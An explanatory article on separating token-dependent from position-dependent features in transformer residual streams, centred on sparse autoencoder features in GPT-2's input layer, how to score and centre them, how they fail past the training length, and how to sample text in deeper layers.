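# Token-dependent and position-dependent features in transformer residual streams, and how to separate them

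## What a residual stream vector carries at each position

Token-dependent and position-dependent features are patterns in the internal vectors of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. A token-dependent feature activates for a particular word or word fragment anywhere in the text, while a position-dependent feature activates at a particular position, whatever word is there. Both occur in the same vectors, along with features that depend on earlier words, and the kinds are easy to confuse.

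### From a sentence to vectors

A language model first cuts its input into tokens: whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which interpretability researchers still use as a standard specimen, has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. For most common words the token includes the space in front. So "The dog saw the cat and the bird" becomes eight tokens, at positions 0 to 7, with " the" at positions 3 and 6. (The capitalised "The" at position 0 is a separate vocabulary entry with a vector of its own.)

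GPT-2 has two lookup tables. One holds a learned vector for every token in the vocabulary, the token embedding; the other holds a learned vector for each of 1,024 positions, the positional embedding. In the smallest GPT-2 each vector is 768 numbers long. The model adds the two:

$$x_i^{(0)} = e_{t_i} + p_i$$

where $t_i$ is the token at position $i$. The two occurrences of " the" therefore enter as $e_{\text{the}}+p_3$ and $e_{\text{the}}+p_6$. Subtract one from the other and the word cancels, which leaves $p_6-p_3$, the same difference that any other token would give at those two positions. Nothing about dogs or cats has reached either vector yet.

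This sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers read from it, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

The layers come in pairs. An attention layer moves information between positions: each of its heads computes weights over the positions it can attend to, takes the weighted sum of (linearly transformed) vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. A feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with $l$ for the layer:

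$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(X_{\le i}^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

The subscript $\le i$ represents the causal mask, which lets a token attend to itself and earlier tokens but not later ones. In the first attention layer, the " the" at position 6 can therefore receive information from " cat", but the " the" at position 3 can't. From then on, the two vectors differ in context as well as position, so subtracting one from the other no longer isolates the effect of either. An exact separation is possible at the input because one can list all of the roughly 51 million combinations of token and position, but later layers have far too many possible contexts to list.

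### Rotary models have to compute position

Most recent open models skip the positional embedding. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, call rotary encoding (RoPE) the dominant choice in open-source language models. Here the stream starts as the token embedding alone, and position comes in only inside attention. Each head computes a query vector $q$ for the position that is attending and a key vector $k$ for each position it might attend to; their dot product sets the attention weight. RoPE splits both vectors into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the position. With $R(m)$ for the rotation at position $m$,

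$$\langle R(m)\,q,\; R(n)\,k\rangle = q^\top R(n-m)\,k$$

so the two positions enter the score only through their difference. The value vectors, which are what the head actually carries across, stay unrotated, as one can see in the step-by-step version in *Translution* (2025). Any information about absolute position that turns up in the stream of such a model is something the layers have worked out.

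*Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) compares versions of the text encoder NeoBERT using probes, which are small models trained to predict a quantity from a vector. At layer 0, a probe for a token's position reached an R² of 0.99 (1 is perfect) with added position embeddings and 0.10 with rotary encoding. With rotary encoding, R² did not exceed 0.32 at any layer.

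A causal mask can give rotary models position features. NeoBERT has no such mask because it is an encoder, in which tokens attend in both directions. If a text begins with a BOS token (the special token that marks the beginning) and a head spreads its attention evenly, the head covers $i+1$ tokens at position $i$. The BOS token therefore supplies $1/(i+1)$ of the result: half at position 1, a third at position 2, and about 1% at position 100. A feed-forward layer could compute the position from that share. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that a causal transformer with no positional encoding can have weights with which the first layer writes absolute position into its output. Training might never find those weights, but Haviv, Ram and colleagues probed trained models of this kind in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings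 Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) and found that they do learn absolute position implicitly.

The share $1/(i+1)$ distinguishes early positions well but later ones poorly. It drops by 0.5 between positions 0 and 1, and by about 0.0001 between positions 100 and 101. We would therefore expect early positions to become distinct first, and Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) found roughly this in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*. They took versions of the small model TinyLlama that add no position vector at the input and averaged the hidden states at each position over some 32,000 texts. After layer 1, only the first four or so positions had clearly distinct averages; by layer 7, the averages were spread out across all positions. When they removed the first four tokens' contribution to attention, the averages beyond position 256 no longer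 resembled the originals in the model with no positional encoding (cosine similarity −0.16), but changed much less in the model with rotary encoding (0.84).

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) trained models on sequences with a positional bias at the beginning or at the end. Models with a causal mask and no positional encoding learned only the bias at the beginning. The paper concludes that the mask makes a model favor early positions but does not substitute for a positional code. This may not conflict with the TinyLlama result, since later layers could sharpen a crude early signal, but it is a reason not to assume that every model has a fine-grained position code somewhere in its stream.

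A model needs a fixed reference point to work out absolute position from relative offsets, but a causal mask isn't the only possible source of one. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) studied image models, which have no causal mask. In those with rotary position embeddings, positional structure was absent at the input and reached 68–100% of its peak by block 4. Row and column probes there were 95–100% accurate for patches at the edge of the image and 14–56% accurate in the interior, so the reference point seems to be the image border.

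In a causal model, the token at position 0 can attend only to itself, so its vector at every layer depends only on that token. Ruscio and colleagues ran eight prompts that all began with BOS through a Llama and a Mistral model. They found no variation at position 0 in any layer they measured, and the vector there was about 14 times as long as is typical at later positions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the first position's norm in GPT-2 small is more than ten times that of the others, except in the early layers and the last one. Vectors this large can dominate an average over positions if position 0 is included.

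If BOS is always at position 0, no amount of ordinary text can show whether a feature that fires there depends on the token or the position. Separating the two requires moving the token. Ruscio and colleagues did this to study the large share of attention that BOS usually receives. When they put BOS at position 8, attention concentrated at position 8, though in Llama a good part of it stayed at position 0.

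### Neurons and sparse autoencoders

So far "feature" has meant little more than "pattern". The most obvious candidate for a unit is the neuron, one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer, but single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that rewrites a stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, write it as

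$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of the encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a direction, and its dot product with $x$ measures how far $x$ points in that direction. The bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts the result, and the function $\sigma$ acts as a threshold; the simplest choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is $f(x)$, the list of feature activations, most of them zero. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ then multiplies each activation by that feature's vector and adds the products to approximate $x$.

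*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a common training loss, the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the total size of the activations. The penalty makes the code sparse. The loss has no term for tokens, positions or meanings. If position accounts for much of the variation in the stream, some features will represent position, but they won't be labelled as such.

### Kinds of feature

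A feature's activation is a function $f(t, i, c)$ of the current token $t$, its position $i$ and the tokens $c$ before it. A *token-dependent* feature changes only with $t$. A *position-dependent* feature changes only with $i$. A *context-dependent* feature changes with $c$ when $t$ and $i$ are fixed.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a token-level feature that fires on "dis", whether the word continues as "disclosed" or "disordered". Mannes and colleagues found about 20 position features out of 3,840 in image models with added embeddings, most of them tied to a narrow band of rows or columns.

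In the language model Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found pairs of context-dependent features that seem to represent different things depending on what the text is about. One pair distinguished casino facts from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test this, they steered the model toward one side of a pair and had a language model judge which side the continuation resembled. For the eleven best pairs, the judge called 2–5% of cases unclear when it compared the continuation with passages from the same text, and 53–80% when the passages came from other texts. They acknowledge that the features might instead encode something general that nobody has managed to describe.

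The same team found features that vary with distance from the start of the current sentence. These features are position-dependent if position is counted from the start of the sentence, but context-dependent if it is counted from the start of the text, because earlier tokens determine where the current sentence began. Here, position means distance from the start of the input unless another starting point is named.

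A feature can also depend on both token and position, firing on one token but only early in a text. Such a feature needs no context, and it can arise even at GPT-2's input, which is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that " the" contributes 2 along a feature's encoder direction and other tokens contribute 0, that early positions contribute +1 and late ones −1, and that the bias is −1.5. An early " the" gives 2 + 1 − 1.5 = 1.5, so the feature fires. A late " the" and an early " dog" each give −0.5, a late " dog" gives −2.5, and the threshold turns all three into zero. Because of the threshold, the activation is not the sum of a token part and a position part, even though the input is.

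### Three averages that look alike

People use averages to measure how a feature or a whole stream vector depends on token or position, and three of these averages are easy to confuse. Suppose for now that the vector at position $i$ of text $s$ is the sum $m + p_i + e_t + c_s$, where $m$ is the overall mean, $p_i$ depends on the position, $e_t$ depends on the token, and $c_s$ is shared by the whole text. Suppose also that $p_i$ averages to zero over all positions, $e_t$ over all tokens, and $c_s$ over all texts.

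| Average | Fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over tokens, at one position | position $i$ | $m + p_i$ |
| Over positions, for one token | token $t$ | $m + e_t$ |
| Over positions, within one text | text $s$ | $m + c_s$ + the mean of that text's token parts |

Averaging residual stream vectors over many tokens at the same position isolates position, while averaging one token's vectors over all positions isolates token identity. Averaging over the positions of a single text gives something like its topic, because position cancels and leaves the part the vectors share plus the text's mix of words. In a recipe, tokens such as " oven" and " flour" make up a large share of that mix.

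Two of these averages are easy to confuse because both can be called a "mean over positions". Averaging over positions gives token identity if the data are a table of every token at every position, but the identical line of code gives topic if the data are a batch of texts. Averaging over the texts in that batch at each position gives the position part, provided that roughly the same mix of tokens appears at every position. Dong and colleagues use this average to decompose whole vectors.

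A position-dependent feature can look token-dependent in a feature list. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing SAE features, has a page called *0-RES-JB* for an SAE on GPT-2 small's input vectors, with 24,576 features and a context size of 128 tokens. The page lets users search for the top features of each token in a text. If " dog" is at position 10, a hypothetical feature that fires at strength 5 on every token at positions 8 to 15 may well come out on top, as it would for " law" or a comma in the same position. If features are instead ranked by their average activation on a token over all 128 positions, this one scores 5 × 8/128, about 0.3, for every token in the vocabulary. That places it just behind the few features specific to each token, and someone who looks up only " dog" will reasonably suppose that it has to do with dogs.

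The search page also has a density threshold, which limits how often a feature can fire and is set to 0.75%. A feature that fires at exactly one position in every 128-token text has a density of 1/128, or 0.78%. Dropping every feature above the threshold would remove even position features this narrow, but it would also remove features for common tokens such as " the", so it wouldn't separate position features from token features.

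The opposite mistake is to label a token feature as a concept. If the sample is mostly news, the strongest examples for a feature that fires on " court" will be full of judges and appeals, and a label such as "legal proceedings" would look well supported. Testing the feature on a sentence about a tennis court would reveal the error. In *Tokenized SAEs* (2025), 76% of the features in an SAE at layer 8 of GPT-2 responded to at least one token presented without context. Some of these features may also respond to context, so 76% is not a count of purely token-dependent features, but it is high enough that it makes sense to rule out the token before labeling a feature as a concept.

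## Separating the two exactly where token and position are simply added

At GPT-2's input there is no context yet, so a feature's activation is a function $f(t,i)$ of only the token $t$ and position $i$. In *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, Chughtai and Lau (2024) used this to examine an SAE on every input it could receive, instead of on a sample of text. Their research note is informal and came from a few days' exploration during a training programme for AI safety researchers, but this matters less than it otherwise would because anyone with the weights can repeat the calculation.

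The SAE is the one on Neuronpedia's 0-RES-JB page, with 24,576 features and a context size of 128. It belongs to a set of twelve that Joseph Bloom released with *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, and that *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) calls the de facto reference release for this model. Bloom trained each one on 300 million tokens of web text. By his figures, the layer-0 SAE accounts for 99.15% of the variance in its input with about 12 features active per token. (A fifth of its features never fire at all.)

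Chughtai and Lau's hypothesis was that every feature has the form

$$f(t,i) = g(t) + h(i)$$

where one of the two parts is zero for all inputs. If $h$ is zero, the feature is token-dependent (the note says "semantic"). If $g$ is zero, it is position-dependent.

### Building the grid

The SAE's training data included only the first 128 positional embeddings. Adding each of the 50,257 token embeddings to each of these gives about 6.4 million vectors, and the SAE turns each vector into 24,576 activations, one per feature. The activations of a single feature form a token-by-position grid, with one row per token and one column per position. This grid is constant along each row for a token-dependent feature and along each column for a position-dependent feature.

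The grids for all the features hold about 1.6 × 10¹¹ activations, or some 630 GB at four bytes each. There's no need to store them, because the scores below use only averages, and a program can build those up a few tokens at a time:

```
A = W_E @ W_enc.T                              # one row per token
B = (W_pos[:128] - b_dec) @ W_enc.T + b_enc    # one row per position

pos_sum = zeros(128, 24576)
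for chunk in split(A, 64):                     # 64 tokens at a time
    f = relu(chunk[:, None, :] + B[None, :, :])
    pos_sum += f.sum(0)                        # add up over tokens
    save(f.mean(1))                            # average over positions

pos_mean = pos_sum / 50257
```

Each pass through the loop holds 64 × 128 × 24,576 activations, about 0.8 GB, and then discards them. Each token's average over positions is final after its pass, because that pass covers all 128 positions. The averages over tokens are final only after the last pass, but the running sum takes up only 13 MB. The full table of averages over positions takes up 4.9 GB, but someone who only wants the top ten features for each token can keep just those.

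The first two lines also save computation by multiplying the token embeddings and the positional embeddings by the encoder separately, so the encoder processes 50,385 vectors instead of 6.4 million. Each cell of the grid then requires one addition and one threshold.

The grid includes BOS at every position, so one can tell a BOS feature from a feature for position 0. But an SAE's activations are extrapolations for any combination of token and position missing from its training data. For example, SAELens, a software library for training SAEs, has an option that puts BOS at the start of every training sequence, and with that option on, " dog" never occurs at position 0. If a feature's scores change a lot when one leaves out column 0, such missing combinations are a likely reason. Many cells for rare tokens will also have had no training examples, because although 300 million training tokens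 average about 47 per cell, most of them are common words.

### Only the threshold mixes token and position

Before the threshold, a feature's value is exactly a token part plus a position part. Write $w$ for the feature's encoder direction and $b$ for its bias. Bloom's SAEs subtract the decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ from the input before encoding it, so the pre-activation is

$$a(t,i) = w\cdot(e_t + p_i - b_{\text{dec}}) + b = w\cdot e_t \;+\; w\cdot p_i \;+\; \text{constant}$$

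The two parts would no longer simply add up if the SAE rescaled each input vector by its own length, as some other SAEs for GPT-2 do. The length of $e_t+p_i$ depends on both the token and the position. If position contributes 2 to the dot product, and the whole vector has length 4 with one token and 5 with another, then after rescaling the same position contributes 0.5 in one case and 0.4 in the other. Bloom lists no normalisation among his settings. The option in SAELens would do no harm in any case, because it multiplies all vectors by one common factor, which leaves the sum a sum. For an SAE with unclear settings there is a quick test: take two tokens and two positions, and check that

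$$a(t_1,i_1) - a(t_1,i_2) - a(t_2,i_1) + a(t_2,i_2) = 0$$

up to rounding error.

The remaining complication is the threshold, which kept the early " the" feature in the previous section from being a sum of two parts. How far a feature departs from a sum depends on what the threshold cuts off. Suppose a feature's pre-activation is −1 for " dog" at position 5, 2 for " the" at position 5, and 1 for " dog" at position 0. The pre-activations are additive, and switching from " dog" to " the" raises them by 3, so " the" at position 0 has a pre-activation of 1 + 3 = 4. The threshold changes only the −1, which becomes an activation of 0. If the activations were additive too, " the" at position 0 would have an activation of 2 + 1 = 3 instead of 4. The difference of 1 is the amount the threshold cut off for " dog" at position 5.

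The same argument holds for any numbers. If the threshold cuts off a negative value anywhere in a feature's grid, the feature can't be the sum of a token part and a position part that both vary. SAE features are inactive on most inputs, so the threshold cuts off nearly all of them somewhere. For these features, the second half of the hypothesis (that one part is zero) follows from the first half (that the activation is a sum). The remaining question is whether the SAE has features that require a particular token at a particular position, as the early " the" feature does.

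A feature is perfectly token-dependent only if $w\cdot p_i$ is the same at every position. Nothing in training forces these values to be exactly equal, so a real token feature should vary slightly with position along each row.

### Two scores, and how they go wrong

To find position features, Chughtai and Lau averaged each feature over all tokens at each position, and took the largest of the 128 averages. This is the position score. To find the features that matter for a given token, they averaged over positions instead, which gives the token score:

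$$P = \max_i \; \frac{1}{V}\sum_{t} f(t,i), \qquad\qquad T(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} f(t,i)$$

with $V = 50{,}257$ tokens and $N = 128$ positions. A feature has one position score, but it has a separate token score for every token.

Both scores measure how strongly a feature fires, which isn't quite the same as how much it depends on position or token. For example, in a grid with two tokens and four positions, feature A fires with strength 5 on " cat" at every position and never on " dog". Feature B fires with strength 2 at position 2 on both tokens. Feature C fires with strength 3 on both tokens at every position.

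| Feature | On " cat", positions 0–3 | On " dog", positions 0–3 | Position score | Token score for " cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| B | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |

B is the only feature here related to position, but it has the lowest position score. C has the highest, although it carries no information. C also ranks second for " cat", so in a list of the top features for that token it would look like a second cat feature.

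The remedy for the position score is to subtract the feature's grand mean (its average over the whole grid) from each of its position means before taking the largest. For the token score, it is to subtract the feature's mean token score over all tokens. In a complete grid the two subtracted values are equal, because averaging over positions and then over tokens counts every cell once.

| Feature | Grand mean | Centred position score | Centred token score for " cat" |
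|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Now B is the only feature with a position score above zero, and A is the only one with a token score above zero.

The two-token example exaggerates the fault for GPT-2. Suppose A fires at 5 on " cat" and on no other token in a vocabulary of 50,257. Its mean at every position is 5/50,257, about 0.0001, so it drops to the bottom of the position list without any centring. The larger vocabulary doesn't change C's average, because the values being averaged are all still 3. Features between these extremes can still be a problem. Bloom gives the example of a feature that represents whether a token begins with a space. If such a feature fired at 5 on half the vocabulary, its raw position score would be 2.5, the same as A's in the two-token grid.

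Another choice is how much each token should count. The plain average gives " the" the same weight as a string of symbols that turns up once in a million words. One can instead weight each token by its frequency in text:

$$P_q = \max_i \sum_t q_t\, f(t,i)$$

where the weights $q_t$ add up to 1. Suppose " the" makes up 4% of a text. A feature that fires at 5 on " the" alone then has a raw position score of 0.2 instead of 0.0001, about two thousand times as much, so the fault that the large vocabulary had hidden comes back for common words. The centred score for this feature is zero with either weighting, provided that the weights are the same at every position and the grand mean uses them too.

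For a feature that depends on token and position together, the weighting changes even the centred score. If a feature fires only on " the" at early positions, the plain average shows almost no effect of position, while the frequency-weighted average shows the feature firing more at the beginning of texts. Both are correct, but the plain average describes the SAE's response over the whole vocabulary, while the weighted one is closer to what a reader would observe in real text. Weighting also reduces the influence of rare tokens, for which the SAE had little training data.

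Centring can miss a feature that clearly depends on position. If a feature fires at 3 everywhere except at one position in 128, its largest position mean exceeds its grand mean by only 3/128, or about 0.02. Using the largest absolute difference from the grand mean would detect it. Among equally strong features, centring also gives lower scores to those that fire at more positions. A feature that fires at 5 throughout the first half of the positions has a centred score of 2.5, while one that fires at 5 at a single position scores nearly 5.

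### About fifty position features

Chughtai and Lau used the raw scores. They found that position scores drop rapidly down the list of features, and that only about 50 of the 24,576 features seemed to be positional. This count is approximate because it depends on the chosen cutoff.

The faults of the raw score probably did not inflate it by much. They also plotted the features' activations against position, and found that many of the positional ones varied little from token to token and were active only over a limited range of positions. A feature like C would have been a flat line in these plots, and a feature for tokens that begin with a space would have varied a lot between tokens. The training setup also makes constant features less likely. The decoder bias can supply whatever all the inputs have in common without increasing the sparsity penalty, and Bloom initialized it at the geometric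 median of the activations because this seemed to help avoid features that are always active.

The fifty position features are only 0.2% of the dictionary, but every position activates some of them, so they include at least one of the dozen or so features active on a typical vector. Many are therefore dense in Bloom's sense (firing on more than 1% of tokens, or more than 10%). One can say exactly when a position feature fires, although Bloom says that dense features seem generally uninterpretable.

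The shape of these features comes from the positional embeddings. Plotted against position, the pre-activation of a position feature is close to a sine wave, much like the position neurons that others had found in GPT-2's feed-forward layers. It rises above zero once within the 128 positions, and ReLU removes the rest, which leaves a single bump. With invented numbers, a feature whose pre-activation is

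$$a(i) = 3\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(i-60)}{150}\right) - 2$$

for every token would fire from position 40 to position 80, peak at 60 with an activation of 1, and be silent everywhere else up to position 127.

Early positions get more and stronger features. Each of the first few positions has at least one feature to itself, and sometimes several, while a single feature covers a whole range of later positions. Chughtai and Lau attribute this to GPT-2's positional embeddings, which are more spread out at the beginning. They argue that the sparsity penalty discourages the SAE from learning very similar features, and neighbouring embeddings at later positions point in nearly the same direction. The encoder's form also makes it hard for a feature to distinguish neighbouring later positions. To fire at position 100 but not at 101, a feature needs a pre-activation that crosses zero between them, and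 the two pre-activations differ by $w\cdot(p_{100}-p_{101})$. If the embeddings are almost identical, that difference is tiny unless $w$ is very long.

If so, the number 50 depends on this SAE as well as on GPT-2. A larger dictionary might divide the same 128 positions among more features. Chughtai and Lau suspect that positional embeddings would be a good toy problem for studying this subdivision, usually called feature splitting. They predict that the number of position features will change in a regular way with the size of the dictionary, but they didn't test this.

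They also question how much a list of position features explains, even when every label on it is accurate. "Fires from position 40 to 80" may correctly describe a feature, but fifty such descriptions don't show that the positional embeddings lie along a curve, with neighbouring positions close together. The directions of the feature vectors contain that information. One could publish the whole matrix of those directions, which they plotted against the positional embeddings, but they say a large matrix of numbers isn't an explanation.

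For individual tokens, they plotted the features with the highest token scores. A typical plot has a few flat lines, some high and some low, with a row of bumps underneath. The lines are token features, which fire equally at all positions, and the bumps are position features, which fire one after another as the position increases. A and C would both be flat lines in the plot for " cat", so distinguishing them requires a second plot, for " dog", where A would disappear and C would remain. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) places 331 of the 364 single-token features it found in GPT-2 small at layer 0, which is consistent with that layer being rich in token features.

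Chughtai and Lau conclude that the two kinds of feature are "(almost) entirely disjoint" at layer 0, where an earlier version of the note said "entirely disjoint". They don't quantify the "almost", but the grid could be used to estimate it. A feature that fires only on an early " the" gets a positive centred position score and a positive centred token score, so counting the features that score well above zero on both would give a first estimate of the overlap. The hypothesis was also plausible in advance, because the token and position parts of the input are separate, each recurs in a huge number of combinations, and learning them separately takes far fewer features than learning the combinations. None of this holds in later layers, where attention mixes the two, and Chughtai and Lau say they don't expect the separation to last there.

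### Past position 128

GPT-2 has 1,024 positional embeddings, and the SAE's training data contained 128 of them. Chughtai and Lau extended the grid to later positions and found that the layer-0 SAE's reconstruction error there is significantly worse than that of a random vector with about the same norm as the input. Others had already noticed that SAEs can fail on texts longer than their training texts.

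A random vector is an easy baseline to beat. In 768 dimensions, it is nearly perpendicular to any given target, so if the two have the same length, the squared error is about twice the target's squared length. An output of all zeros would give half that error. To do worse than random, the SAE's output has to be longer than the input or point away from it, so the active features must be adding vectors that don't belong there.

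The position features do this by firing at the wrong positions. Each one was active in a narrow range during training, but some become active again at late positions, so the SAE's output resembles its output for a much earlier position. This could happen with the invented feature above, whose wave repeats every 150 positions. If the pattern continues, the feature fires again from position 190 to 230, and at position 210 the decoder adds the vector that belongs to position 60.

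Token features also fail beyond the training range. Their activations on a given token are stable within that range but become noisy past it, and features that had been inactive on the token start to fire. In Chughtai and Lau's example, a feature for arrows such as "->" also fires on the fragment "leep" late in a text.

Their explanation is that the encoder has to separate many features whose directions overlap, and that it learned to do so only for the vectors in its training data. Those vectors did not include the embeddings of positions 128 and beyond, so the encoder has no features for reconstructing these embeddings, and training did not keep them from interfering with the features it does have.

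Suppose the arrow feature's pre-activation is 6 on "->", −1 on "leep" and −4 on most other tokens, and that positions 0 to 127 all contribute about the same amount. If $w\cdot p_i$ is 1.5 higher at position 700, the pre-activation there is 1.5 higher for every token, because it is a sum of a token term and a position term. It rises to 7.5 on "->" and to 0.5 on "leep", so the feature starts to fire on "leep", but it stays silent on most other tokens, at −2.5. As the shift grows, the interference first causes false firing on the tokens just below the threshold. Each of the other features has its own shift at position 700, and those with a positive shift may also start to fire on unrelated tokens.

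So whether a feature counts as token-dependent can depend on the range of positions. The arrow feature is token-dependent over positions 0 to 127 but not over all 1,024.

Chughtai and Lau suggest that fine-tuning the SAE on a small amount of longer text might repair it, though they didn't try it. At the input layer, one can also avoid the problem without training. Since the positional embeddings are known, one can replace $p_{700}$ with $p_{50}$, run the SAE, and add $p_{700}-p_{50}$ to its output. The reconstruction error is then exactly what it would have been at position 50. This doesn't work at later layers, where position is no longer a separate term that one can swap.

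They add that the length failure may not matter much in practice, because modern language models don't use learned absolute positional embeddings. SAEs for the Pythia models, which use rotary encoding, don't seem to have the same problem. That comparison may not isolate the effect of rotary encoding, since in at least one case the Pythia SAEs were also trained on different data, with sequences of varying length. At the input, however, the effect is clear. A rotary model adds no position vector there, so every column of its grid is the same, and an SAE trained there can't have any position features that could fail.

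## Estimating token and position effects from text in deeper layers

Each cell of the grid at GPT-2's input holds a single activation, because token and position determine the whole vector. After the first attention layer this is no longer true. The vector for " the" at position 6 then also depends on the six tokens before it, and there are about 1.6 × 10²⁸ ways to fill those six places. A cell now holds a distribution of activations, and one can only estimate its mean from a sample:

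$$m(t,i) = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim D}\,[\,f(t,i,c)\,]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of texts that the earlier tokens $c$ come from. Changing $D$ changes $m$, even for the same feature in the same model, so an estimate of $m$ means little without a description of the text used to compute it.

The first column, and sometimes the second, can still be computed exactly. Position 0 has nothing before it, so running each of the 50,257 tokens on its own gives that column at every layer. If BOS is always at position 0, position 1 has only one possible prefix, so its column can be computed exactly too.

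The other columns need a lot of text. A hundred samples in each of the 6.4 million cells would take 640 million tokens even if text filled the cells evenly, which it doesn't. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a far smaller grid, with words as rows and two columns, noun and verb. In 706,323 words of English, only 78 word forms occurred at least ten times in each column. A realistic token-by-position grid might therefore cover a few hundred common tokens and group the positions into bands, such as 1–7, 8–31 and 32–127.

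### Which text to sample

Natural text shows what a feature does on the inputs a model normally gets. But titles, capital letters and opening phrases tend to come early in a text, so a token feature can look like a position feature.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a feature that may be a case of this. The paper classes it as positional because it fires on many different tokens but at few positions. Its entropy over tokens is 6.32 bits, the same as for about 80 equally common tokens. In the five sample texts, however, it fires on the opening tokens "Every", "Ser", "Deb", "Fred" and "Buy", which are all capitalised and have no leading space. A feature for capitalised tokens without a leading space would fire on the same five, and if such tokens were rare later in the texts, it would also fire at few positions. The feature's most frequent tokens include "package" and "#", which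 counts against this explanation, though both are common first tokens in code files.

One way to break the link between token and position is to start each sample at a random point in a longer text. Every position then gets nearly the same mix of tokens, while the context stays natural. This seems the best default for separating token effects from position effects. The samples often begin mid-sentence, so they are less suitable for studying how a model processes the opening of a document.

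Another problem with samples that start at document boundaries is that late positions come only from long documents. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) tested several models on 128 Wikipedia passages, cut off at 128 tokens. Their token counts for Llama suggest that 79 passages were shorter than the limit. An average at position 120 would therefore describe a different and smaller set of texts than an average at position 5. Using only texts that fill the window avoids this.

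Even with random offsets, later tokens have more context, which can confound estimates of position effects. Suppose a feature fires on French text, but only after four or five French words. Its mean activation rises over the first few positions in a sample of natural text, even if the feature doesn't depend on position. Shuffling the tokens within each text gives every token the same chance of landing at every position, but doesn't remove this rise, since a shuffled French text still consists of French words. Using random tokens from the whole vocabulary does remove it. If a feature still varies with position on random tokens, topic can't be the reason. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, found that the positional structure of whole vectors persists on such input. However, a feature that needs meaningful context may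 never fire on random tokens, and its inactivity there is little evidence of how it behaves on text.

The choice between equal and frequency weighting also becomes harder in deeper layers. At the input, equal weighting adds no sampling error because the grid is complete. In deeper layers, where each cell is an estimate, it gives a token with three samples as much influence as one with three thousand. A compromise is to weight tokens equally but use only common ones. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) did this with 100 word types chosen at random from the 5,000 most frequent and 1,000 occurrences of each. This design balances the tokens, but measuring position would also require balancing the positions within each token.

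### The first position and BOS

The vector at the first position, position 0, can be more than ten times as long as the others, and one extreme value per text is enough to ruin an estimate. Suppose a feature's activation is always 60 at position 0, and is 1 or 0 with equal probability at each of the next 127 positions. Position then accounts for 99% of the feature's variance, but for none of it if position 0 is excluded.

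Delisle and Tan measured how much such extremes matter for whole vectors in the middle layer of several models. They calculated the share of variance along the first principal component, the direction in which the vectors vary most, then recalculated it without certain tokens.

| Model and input | All tokens | Without the first position | Without special tokens either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
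| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS in the input | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no BOS in the input | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

Dropping the first position is enough for GPT-2, and for Llama when the input has a BOS token. It does almost nothing for Pythia and Qwen, which must have extreme vectors elsewhere. Llama without BOS behaves like Pythia and Qwen, so it is better to include BOS in Llama's input and exclude it from the averages than to omit it from the input. In Gemma, dropping the first position in the array removed little of the effect, but dropping special tokens by name removed most of it, perhaps because padding in front of the shorter texts had moved BOS away from the first position. It is safer to identify BOS by its token than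 by its index.

For models like Qwen, one can filter by length instead. In the related Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed every vector longer than five times the median. At layer 7 this removed 0.8% of the vectors, about one per 128-token text, and the first component's share fell from 99.7% to 2.9%. The filter could remove more vectors from some cells of the grid than from others, so one should check which tokens and positions it removes.

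Leaving BOS out of an average doesn't remove its influence on later tokens, which can still attend to it. When Ruscio and colleagues replaced the BOS embedding in a Llama model before running it, the absolute-position component they measured at early positions shrank by 40%. Estimates made with BOS in the input are therefore not directly comparable to estimates made without it, even if both skip position 0.

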